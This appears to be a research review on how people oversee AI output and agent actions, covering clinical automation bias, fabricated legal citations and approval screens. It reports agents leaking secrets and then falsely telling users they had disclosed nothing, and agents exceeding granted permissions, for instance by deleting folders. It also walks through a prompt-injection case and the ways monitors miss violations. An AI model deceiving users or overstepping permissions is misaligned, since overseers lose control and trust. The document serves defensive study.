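In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions using an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from lead author Orson Xu's department, reports that the explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing rationale for bad advice. Medical students, who have clinical knowledge but little practice, deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did.

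Xu's explanation is that experts can compare the AI's reasoning with what they already know. Someone with less experience may treat the reasoning itself as part of the evidence.

Even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. Reviewers also usually see an agent's answer before forming their own. For example, an accountant approving payroll sees the finished total before she has thought about what it should be.

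### Radiologists with more and less experience

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues measured how much seniority helps. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category (a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks). The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

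| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so an employer could not have identified the better reviewers from those cases. Experience made a large difference when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of those mammograms right. Some of the drop in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions reflects how much the right ones helped.

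Later studies of pathologists, who examine tissue samples, found smaller effects. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI assistance. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them, but only 12 assessments met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias "in its purest form" about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not measurably change how often it happened but appeared to make its effects more severe.

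These lower figures do not prove that pathologists resist bad advice better than radiologists. The mammography experiment counted every incorrect rating that followed a wrong suggestion, including any the radiologist would have made alone. The pathology studies were designed to count only errors the AI had caused. The radiologists also faced planted errors in 30% of the later cases, whereas the AI in the lung trial was wrong about 2% of the time.

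Seniority helps more consistently. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites research in which junior trainees and non-specialists were more likely to agree with incorrect AI output. It also reports that people defer to AI more when an answer is harder to check.

### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o as well as conventional resources, but did not have to.

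Half of the doctors received ChatGPT's original suggestions, which contained no errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the suggestions, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

Doctors given correct AI suggestions ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose suggestions contained planted errors. Their overall diagnostic reasoning scores were 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively.

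These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because both groups received correct suggestions for three patients. If the groups did equally well on those and all six cases were equally difficult, accuracy in the three altered cases was

2 × 76.1% − 90.5% ≈ 62%

Doctors would have reached the right diagnosis in roughly three of five cases despite the wrong suggestion. Some never looked at the suggestion, so the rate was probably lower among those who read it.

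No group in the trial worked without AI, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of good advice. This qualifies the trial's conclusion that wrong advice degraded the doctors' performance. There was also no untrained group, so the trial did not measure the effect of the course, which may have helped but did not fully protect the doctors from wrong advice.

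### Citations that seemed to support a wrong answer

Researchers need to know what a doctor would have answered alone to separate errors caused by bad advice from those caused by gaps in her own knowledge. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded these unaided answers in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, an AI system that searches dermatology textbooks and guidelines and cites its sources. Their 46 participants worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after specialist training.

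The doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw CORA's answer with extracts from its sources, judged whether each extract supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own. The doctors did not know that CORA was wrong on some questions. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The next table reconstructs what happened to all 736 answers from the counts in the paper.

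| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 473 answers, 467 still right at the end | 48 answers, 31 still right at the end |
| Doctor wrong at first | 171 answers, 110 corrected | 44 answers, none corrected |

CORA was wrong in 92 cases, and the doctor's final answer was also wrong in 61 of them. In 17 of those 61, the doctor had abandoned a correct answer, and in the other 44 the doctor had been wrong from the start. Most of the uncaught errors therefore came from gaps in the doctors' own knowledge, and more scepticism towards AI would not have been enough to correct them.

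The doctors would have scored higher if they had accepted every answer from CORA, which was right 87.5% of the time. They avoided 31 of its errors but gave 67 wrong answers where it was right. Having an expert review AI output therefore does not automatically make the result more accurate. The finding does not show that a clinic should remove the doctor, because exam questions contain all the information needed to answer them, whereas a doctor in a clinic may know things about the patient that the AI does not.

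The citations strongly influenced whether doctors changed their minds. When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept her answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only eight of the 23 where at least one seemed to.

Supportive citations also made doctors more likely to accept correct advice. Counting a refusal to adopt CORA's answer as a denial, their sensitivity when they disagreed with CORA was

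- without apparent support: d′ = z(92.0%) − z(66.0%) ≈ 1.41 − 0.41 ≈ 1.0
- with apparent support: d′ = z(34.8%) − z(23.1%) ≈ −0.39 + 0.74 ≈ 0.35

The doctors rejected far less of the advice, both good and bad, when a citation seemed to support it. The difference in d′ is uncertain because CORA was wrong in so few of these cases. A doctor already inclined to change her answer may also have judged the source more generously, although she was told to assess it separately.

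Chanda and colleagues point out that a source can be about the right disease or drug without containing evidence that the answer is correct. Checking that a citation is on topic is easy and feels like verification. A busy doctor would probably check less than the study's participants, who had to rate every source and were shown the relevant sentences already highlighted.

### Draft replies to patients

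Many health systems now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. The doctor reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it. A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues tested how well this works with 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area. As PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* explains, each doctor received 18 patient messages with drafts, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four:

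- a typing error in the name of a medicine;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that did not recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

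The kind of error made little difference. Fifteen of the 20 doctors missed the child's emergency. At least 13 missed each of the other three errors, and the average implies that the number was close to 13 for each. The doctors were only slightly better at spotting a wrong word on the screen than at noticing a missing warning, although an expert should find the wrong word easier to spot. Some may have seen the misspelt medicine and assumed that the patient would understand.

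Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. Edits therefore do not prove that a reviewer has checked the content.

The experiment had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so we do not know how many would have overlooked the child's emergency without a draft. We also cannot calculate d′ without knowing how often the doctors made unnecessary corrections to the 14 sound drafts.

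Doctors seem to be more selective in real clinics. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies. In three studies of working clinics, staff used between 12% and 20% of the drafts. In one of these, they used only 2.6% of drafts with few or no edits. That is far below the share in the simulation, but participants there were asked to work through every draft, while clinic staff could ignore a draft and write their own.

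Doctors who ignore a draft avoid its errors but lose the time it was supposed to save. In another study in the review, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a larger study in which errors and unnecessary details in the drafts added editing work.

Review works better when doctors have something to compare the draft with. *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor checking a note of her own consultation can compare it with the conversation she heard, and a wrongly transcribed word may look odd in its sentence. Omissions remain difficult to catch because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. In a simulation, clinicians took an average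 of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and AI models sometimes invent these. Checking that a cited case exists is easy and doesn't require a law degree. Free Law Project, a US non-profit, offers a free tool that finds the case a citation refers to.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches data analysis to law students in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) counted 14 US entries involving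 lawyers for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to mid-October.

In one California insurance case, a lawyer used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who used it in a brief. According to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), apparently nobody at either firm checked the research before filing. Each firm may have assumed that the other had.

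The official who received the brief was at first persuaded, or at least intrigued, by the authorities it cited, and came close to including them in a judicial order. He then looked them up, "only to find that they didn't exist", as the ABA Journal quotes him. Despite his training, he had not noticed they were invented when he read the brief, and discovered this only through a simple search.

Approval by a more senior colleague doesn't guarantee that anyone has made this search. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) describes a case handled by the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a child, and her written record cited a nonexistent court ruling three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The child's lawyers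 discovered the problem after receiving the record in October.

The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation for citing a fictitious case "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not affected the outcome. *The Guardian* reported that it understood the citation had come from an AI response to an internet search. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, notes that the Crown Prosecution Service had made this kind of mistake before.

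These cases show that lawyers miss errors that are easy to check, but the database cannot show how often. Calculating a miss rate requires the number of AI errors that lawyers had a chance to catch, including those they corrected before filing. For example, 800 filings with invented cases would mean a miss rate of 80% if AI tools had put invented cases into 1,000 drafts, but only 1% if they had put them into 80,000.

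The database also omits some faulty filings. Charlotin lists only decisions that discuss the use of AI in more than passing, usually where the court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material. An invented case that neither the opposing lawyers nor the judge noticed does not appear in it.

The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. More careful lawyers would also reduce the count, as would a shift to errors that courts are less likely to notice.

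Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The citations in such a brief are real, so a lawyer has to read the cited cases, not just look them up, to see whether they support the argument. To recognise a harmful concession, she also has to know what her client needs.

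Lawyers can also remove the visible sign of an error without correcting the error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which the defendants complained that a brief contained invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had used AI without verifying the citations. They filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

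### Wrong results and wrong procedures in data analysis

An AI-generated analysis can contain an error in its result or in its procedure. Suppose an accountant asks her agent how much a client spent on overtime. If the answer is larger than the client's entire payroll, she will see at once that it is wrong. But if the agent left out every employee whose record had no department code, the total might be 4% too low and look normal. To find the error, she would have to learn that the agent had excluded some employees.

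The marketing and sales professionals in Virk and Liu's experiment faced a similar fault when the AI tested only one price in a range. Its sales estimate for that price could have been correct, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

A clearer layout was enough for nearly everyone in a second group to notice this error, so the participants probably had the knowledge they needed. But they did not see the code, so they could hardly have found the error if the explanation had not mentioned the tested price.

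Asking what would make the result wrong can help an expert find such gaps. The accountant can ask how many employees the agent included and compare the answer with the client's staff list. Like a doctor checking a note against a conversation she remembers, the accountant then has evidence that did not come from the AI.

Experts probably catch errors most reliably when an answer contradicts something they have in mind at that moment, as an impossible overtime total does. Knowing the relevant fact is not enough if they don't think of it while reading. Primary care doctors presumably know the signs of a blood clot, but they may not think to look for them when reading a fluent draft about something else.

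### Drafts and permission prompts

A doctor reviewing a draft message can correct one sentence and send the rest, but a prompt to approve an agent's action usually only lets the user allow or deny it. An accountant who notices a small mistake may allow the action anyway because denying it would hold up her work. The draft message also contains everything the patient will read, while a permission prompt may show only the name of an attachment.

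When an agent asks to send an email and displays the full text, the accountant is in much the same position as the doctors with their draft replies. She could overlook an outdated tax rate as easily as they overlooked outdated vaccination advice. But the doctors' two-thirds miss rate should not be applied directly to her, because it comes from 20 people in a simulation where nearly a quarter of the drafts contained errors. A real reviewer would probably encounter errors less often, which could make her less watchful, but she would also be responsible for the consequences.

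These results apply less well to attacks. The doctors and lawyers in these studies dealt with mistakes that the AI had made or that researchers had planted in its advice. Unlike in the medical task with the hijacked assistant, no hidden instructions were steering an agent. Professionals might still use their knowledge to detect an attack that changed a diagnosis or a payroll total.

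## Approval screens that show consequences

Whether an agent's request is harmful sometimes depends on what the agent did several steps earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example that could come from the accountant's office. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and tells it that the external auditor may receive "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note with planted instructions, copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor.

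The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name is ordinary. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

No reviewer, whether an accountant or a security specialist, could detect the violation from this prompt alone, because the prompt would have looked the same if the agent had put only totals into report.csv. Reviewers would therefore deny the harmful and harmless versions equally often, giving a d′ of 0.

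The accountant could open the attachment and recognise invoice rows at once, but she would be using evidence that was not in the prompt. Opening the file would not always be enough either, because a table of totals might include figures from a client whose data she had told the agent to leave out, and she could not tell this from the table.

### How the ledger traces a file to its sources

The researchers' answer is the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen with a monitor behind it. The monitor works in four steps:

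1. It records every action the agent takes, including the exact details, the files and recipients involved, and the observed effects.
2. It tracks which files the agent made from which data.
3. Before an action with outside consequences, it works out the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps. In the example, this is the transfer of a file made from raw invoice rows to the auditor.
4. It compares this effect with the user's restriction and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown.

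In the second step, a new file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it. If the agent reads z₁ to zₖ and then writes a file z′,

history(z′) ⊇ history(z₁) ∪ … ∪ history(zₖ)

This rule is deliberately cautious, because a file counts as a descendant of an input even if the agent copied nothing from that input. A legitimate file of totals also descends from the raw rows, so the monitor cannot decide the invoice case by ancestry alone. It also has to check how the agent made the file, for instance by adding up the rows or by copying them.

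The verdict is "unknown" when the record is incomplete. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to treat missing evidence as proof of safety or harm.

An approval screen must not rely on the agent's own description of its action, because a hijacked or mistaken agent may describe it wrongly. *AgentTell* found that in 34.5% of the sessions in which agents leaked a secret, they told the user they had disclosed no personal details.

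Hossain and colleagues based the screen on four principles:

- Restate the user's intent by quoting the original restriction word for word.
- Bind the approval to the exact action, using the tool, file and recipient in the monitor's record, and check again if any of these change after the review.
- Combine the action and its relevant history into one statement of the consequence.
- Make every claim checkable by linking it to the recorded events, and show gaps in the evidence as gaps.

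For the invoice request, the screen shows that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would transfer it to the approved auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, but it also shows the accountant's own words, "summary totals only", so she can compare the two. She doesn't need to know what prompt injection is or find the vendor's note.

### Four screens, 80 reviewers

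To test the design, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each person used one of four screens to decide on 12 requests, six of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The d′ values below come from the pooled figures, with each refusal counted as a denial.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | d′ | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
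| Conventional prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 seconds |
| User's restriction and full event log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33.2 seconds |

People with the conventional prompt could still catch some unsafe requests because about a third of these were local violations.

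The miss rate fell by more than half between the first screen and the last, which is unlikely to be chance even with 20 people per screen. Some of the drop came from stricter reviewing. With a d′ of 1.26, reviewers who denied as many benign requests as the ledger group would have approved about 43% of the unsafe ones. The ledger group approved 24.2%, so most of the improvement came from better distinguishing unsafe requests from benign ones.

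Most of the improvement also came from adding information rather than organising it. The third screen added the user's restriction and the event log together, so the experiment cannot show which helped more. Participants were enforcing someone else's restriction, which the first two screens did not display. The accountant would have written the restriction herself, perhaps that morning, and might gain less from seeing it again.

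The effect of organising the evidence is much less certain. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the event log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points in the ledger's favour, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 points against it, which includes no effect. The ledger group also decided about five seconds faster and answered more comprehension questions correctly (81.7% against 76.7%), although the difference in comprehension could also be due to chance.

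The ledger showed no benefit for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved seven of 30 such requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress such a chain too much, and that reviewers may need a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

The paper does not report the participants' professions or expertise, so the study can't show whether domain experts benefit more than other people. An accountant might understand sooner why raw rows matter, but the screen states the relevant connection for everyone.

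Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than in ordinary use. If participants' rates carried over to the invented workload of 10,000 actions with 10 harmful ones, the results would be

| Screen | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Correct denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 4.5 of 10 | about 830 | about 1 in 190 |
| Ledger | 7.6 of 10 | about 1,420 | about 1 in 190 |

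Reviewers using the ledger would stop three more harmful actions, but their denials would be no more likely to be correct than before. At the median review times, the reviews would take about 92 hours instead of 45. Reviewers who rarely saw a violation would probably deny fewer harmless actions than this, but they might also stop reading the extra evidence. So a detailed screen makes most sense for a few consequential actions, such as sending files outside the firm.

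### What the reviewer adds to the monitor

The consequence statements in the experiment were correct, but a real monitor has to infer the consequences. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor on 120 scripted violations and 120 similar harmless cases. It identified 107 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised false alerts on five of the harmless cases and returned "unknown" for two.

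The monitor can also act as an automatic gate that blocks every violation and every unknown case. With small language models from Meta and Alibaba as the agents, the gate gave these results, each out of 120 runs:

| Agent | Unsafe actions carried out, without and with the gate | Harmless tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 → 6 | 104 → 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 → 7 | 110 → 106 |

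Blocking every case the monitor marked as an alert or unknown would have stopped 94.2% of the scripted violations and 5.8% of the harmless cases, a d′ of about 3.1, compared with 1.77 for people using the ledger. The gap may be smaller elsewhere, because the two tests used different cases and the researchers designed both the monitor and its test. There still seems to be little reason for a product with such a monitor to make a person work out a verdict that the software has already produced. The experiment withheld the verdict only to keep the comparison with the event log fair.

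A reviewer also cannot be relied on to catch what this monitor misses. If the monitor does not detect that report.csv contains raw rows, the screen will not show them, and the accountant will again have only an ordinary file name to judge. She may be more confident than before because the screen looks thorough. Green ticks beside wrong claims may have had this effect in the Microsoft study. Hossain and colleagues recognise this danger and call for a study with deliberately wrong summaries.

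The user's most important contribution is stating the restriction before any approval prompt appears. With that restriction to compare against, the monitor recognised 69 of 80 cumulative violations and raised five false alerts among 120 harmless cases. Without it, the monitor recognised only 30 violations and raised 15 false alerts. Checking for sensitive data in general worked much less well than checking against a specific restriction such as "summary totals only".

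She can also judge what the restriction means. If a supplier sent only one invoice this quarter, its "total" reveals the exact amount of that invoice. The accountant might accept sharing that with an auditor but not with a competing supplier, while the monitor would probably allow both.

Unknown cases are also worth her time. When the researchers removed part of the monitor's record, blocking every unknown case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. They propose sending these cases to the reviewer with a note of what evidence is missing. She could then check one fact, such as where a column of figures came from.

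*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes Prudentia, a system that also tracks where data came from and uses this to decide when the agent must ask a person. The paper leaves the design of the screen to future work, but suggests showing where the data came from and labels for whether it is trustworthy or confidential. An accountant would learn more from "raw invoice rows" than from "confidential", because she regularly has good reasons to send confidential files to an auditor.

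### Permissions with narrower limits

The ledger reviews each consequential action, but most agents also offer lasting permissions. If the accountant chooses "always allow" when her agent asks to email a report, she may be permitting it to send any later email, with any attachment, to anyone. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a tool that offers narrower choices, such as allowing files from one folder to go to one recipient. Requests within these limits run without a prompt, and any others trigger a new one. Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, and later approvals cannot override these prohibitions.

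Sixteen people who used AI agents tried ConLeash. Before the study, only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of the agent's actions without a prompt because they fell within limits the user had already approved.

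Participants in Yan's experiment mostly answered "ask" when they had to set one rule for all spending or all deletion. The ConLeash result suggests that people are more willing to decide in advance when a permission covers a particular folder and recipient. Such narrow permissions would reduce the number of prompts while still limiting what the agent can do.

The study measured which options people chose and preferred, but not how many harmful actions they approved. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, but the HAT-Lab participants who were happiest with their alert had missed the attack.

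In three further tasks, participants wrote their own prohibitions, such as never sending a tax form to others. ConLeash enforced 45 of 48, and the failures included "don't touch my photos", which was too vague for it. In a separate test without participants, it had trouble enforcing a rule against inviting outsiders to calendar events because it could not identify which addresses belonged to outsiders. Many of the accountant's rules would have the same problem. "Only the client's own staff" is precise to her, but the software would need a list of them.

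Li and colleagues also replayed 50 work sessions from six software developers. Agents went beyond the limits of an earlier permission 291 times in these sessions, for example by deleting a folder in a different project. ConLeash flagged 278 of these actions. Ordinary "always allow" permissions flagged none, and Claude Code's auto mode, which looks for inherently dangerous actions, stopped six. Not every such action is harmful, and the developers may have wanted many of them, but a flag would have given them a chance to say so.

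A lasting permission should also be easy to withdraw. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research proposals for letting users control agents' permissions, and only six clearly allowed users to change or revoke a permission later.

### Changes that wait for approval

For changes to files, software can show what has happened instead of predicting it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one example, similar to `npm run analyze`, an ordinary command to build a program runs a hidden script that reads a login key and alters the user's settings.

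Their system, YoloFS, holds the agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. Even if the accountant doesn't understand the command to erase a folder, she would understand a list of the 40 client files about to be deleted, and she could reject the change to keep them. This matters because the loss was permanent in 40% of the reports that indicated whether recovery was possible.

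Holding back changes cannot undo a leak, so the system also asks for permission before the agent opens sensitive files. A long list of changes would bring back the problem of attention, particularly if one important deletion appears among hundreds of routine edits.

### Evidence that reviewers can open

A screen can also make verification easier by taking the reviewer straight to the source. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found in *HANSEL* that web agents took an average of 12 steps per task, but only about three of these mattered for checking the answer. Their tool picks out the pages the agent relied on and opens them with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. If the agent looked for a flat in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the wrong location and correct it on the page.

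Fourteen people from a university, half of them from fields such as business and law, each checked eight answers, four of which were wrong. On the tasks they got right, they averaged 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with ordinary source links. When the agent was wrong, they gave the correct answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with the links, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence was higher with HANSEL, at 6.05 out of 7 compared with 4.82. The redesigned trace in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also saved time and raised confidence without a clear gain in accuracy.

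Some participants used the pages to check the answer themselves, while others looked only at whether the agent had taken the expected steps. HANSEL also leaves out about one in seven of the pages that matter, so a reviewer who sees only its selection could miss the decisive one. An empty selection is still useful. When an agent answered a question about wheelchair-accessible bars from memory, there were no pages to show, so a user would have known that the answer still needed checking.

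*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) found that a clearer layout helped 125 students judge AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems. They were right 73.5% of the time with plain text and 80.6–85.6% of the time with three interactive formats that let them go through the solution step by step. However, nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any format. The students also had to identify the faulty step, which is harder to guess. They managed this 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with the best format, a diagram of how the steps depended on each other. The solutions contained everything needed to find the error, whereas an accountant approving an agent's action may need a fact that isn't on the screen.

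Plain wording can also mislead users. Cryptocurrency wallets ask users to sign requests that are often as obscure as an agent's commands. In preliminary research for *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), users noticed amounts, addresses and familiar layouts, and many described the rest as "developer code". They were wary of explicit requests for unlimited spending, but struggled when the dangerous difference was only in the technical details. The clearer they found a request, the more confident they were in their decision (r = 0.71). A fraudulent request can also be clear, so the plain description has to come from software that has worked out what the request will do.

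Better evidence may change experts' opinions without changing their behavior. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a screen on 26 NASA scientists and engineers, who edited AI-written texts about four papers on Mars exploration. The screen split the AI's answers into claims, linked each to its evidence, and marked unsupported claims. It also listed points from the papers that an answer had left out, which reviewers otherwise find hard to notice.

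The researchers in the study trusted the AI less with PaperTrail than with ordinary citations (3.68 against 4.22 out of 7). But they kept about as much of its text. The average similarity between draft and final version was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations. This measure counts changed words, so correcting one wrong number would barely affect it, and the study did not count how many errors people fixed. The researchers were unpaid volunteers working on papers outside their specialities, with a suggested 20 minutes per task.

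Martin-Boyle and colleagues think people kept the AI's text partly because rewriting it was hard work. The accountant would face a similar choice if she could only allow the email to the auditor or deny it and start again. A button that replaces the raw rows with totals and sends the corrected file would make it easier for her to act on her doubts.

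## Training reviewers with phishing trials and simulated attacks

A better screen can show the accountant that her agent is about to send raw invoice rows, but she won't learn from it that a sentence in a supplier's note can cause such a request. Employers usually try to teach this kind of thing through training. Nobody has run a large trial of training for people who supervise agents, so the best evidence comes from trials of phishing training.

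### Simulated phishing at a hospital

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an eight-month trial in 2023 with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The hospital sent each employee about one simulated phishing email a month. Employees who clicked the link saw a web page that depended on which of five groups they had been randomly assigned to at the start. One group saw only an error message. The other four saw either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, in a general version or one adapted to the email they had just fallen for.

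On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the choice of email affected the click rate far more than training did. The table shows six of the ten emails, with a simple average for the four trained groups.

| Subject of the email | Untrained staff who clicked | Trained staff who clicked |
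|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24%. The method also reaches few people at a time, because only those who click get the training. About 10% of recipients clicked on a typical email, but 56% of the staff clicked at least once over the eight months.

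People who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who had left one unfinished. People who completed a page of tips showed no such reduction. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the exercise taught people something. But the exercise also took more effort to finish, so the employees who completed it may already have been more conscientious.

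The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no visible difference either. Staff who had taken it within the past month clicked phishing links about as often as those who were overdue.

These employees included doctors, nurses and finance staff, so the trial is unusually relevant to domain experts. However, the researchers could not compare professions because their data did not identify anyone's job.

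### Why other studies disagree

In a trial by researchers at ETH Zurich, employees who were offered training clicked on simulated phishing emails more often than those who were not. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company, including accountants, IT staff and shop workers. Each received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Half of the employees saw an optional training page whenever they fell for one, for example by entering a password. This half clicked 3,593 times (about 6.1% of the emails), and the other half clicked 3,087 times (about 5.2%).

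The page may have reassured people. In a survey after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Similarly, some HAT-Lab participants trusted their agent more after a warning. Only 151 employees completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

The same trial tested a warning at the top of suspicious emails, which cut the click rate from about 10% to between 3% and 4%. A list of reasons for suspicion added no significant benefit. The company put these warnings only on its own simulated emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test.

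Making training compulsory does not seem to solve the problem. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a trial of 12,511 employees at a US financial technology firm. About half completed a video course with a quiz, nearly all the others completed the same course plus interactive exercises, and the remaining 462 received no training. Everyone received one simulated phishing email within the next three months. Neither course had a significant effect on how many people clicked or reported the email. But the untrained group was so small that the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the hospital's. If about 10% of that group clicked, the margin of error on their click rate alone would be nearly three percentage points.

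Studies that measure knowledge are much more encouraging than those that measure behaviour. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies, using an effect size, d, that gives the difference between averages in standard deviations (not the sensitivity measure d′). Training improved knowledge, attitudes and similar outcomes by 1.02. For behaviour, the estimate was 0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.80. Prümmer and colleagues see a "clear inability" of current training to change behaviour, which is too strong because the interval includes a large benefit as well as none.

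The time since training and the time spent on it explain part of the gap. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which quiz scores returned to their original level four or five months after training, and one in which the gain disappeared after a month. Volunteers in laboratory studies also spend far longer on the material, 15 minutes in one case.

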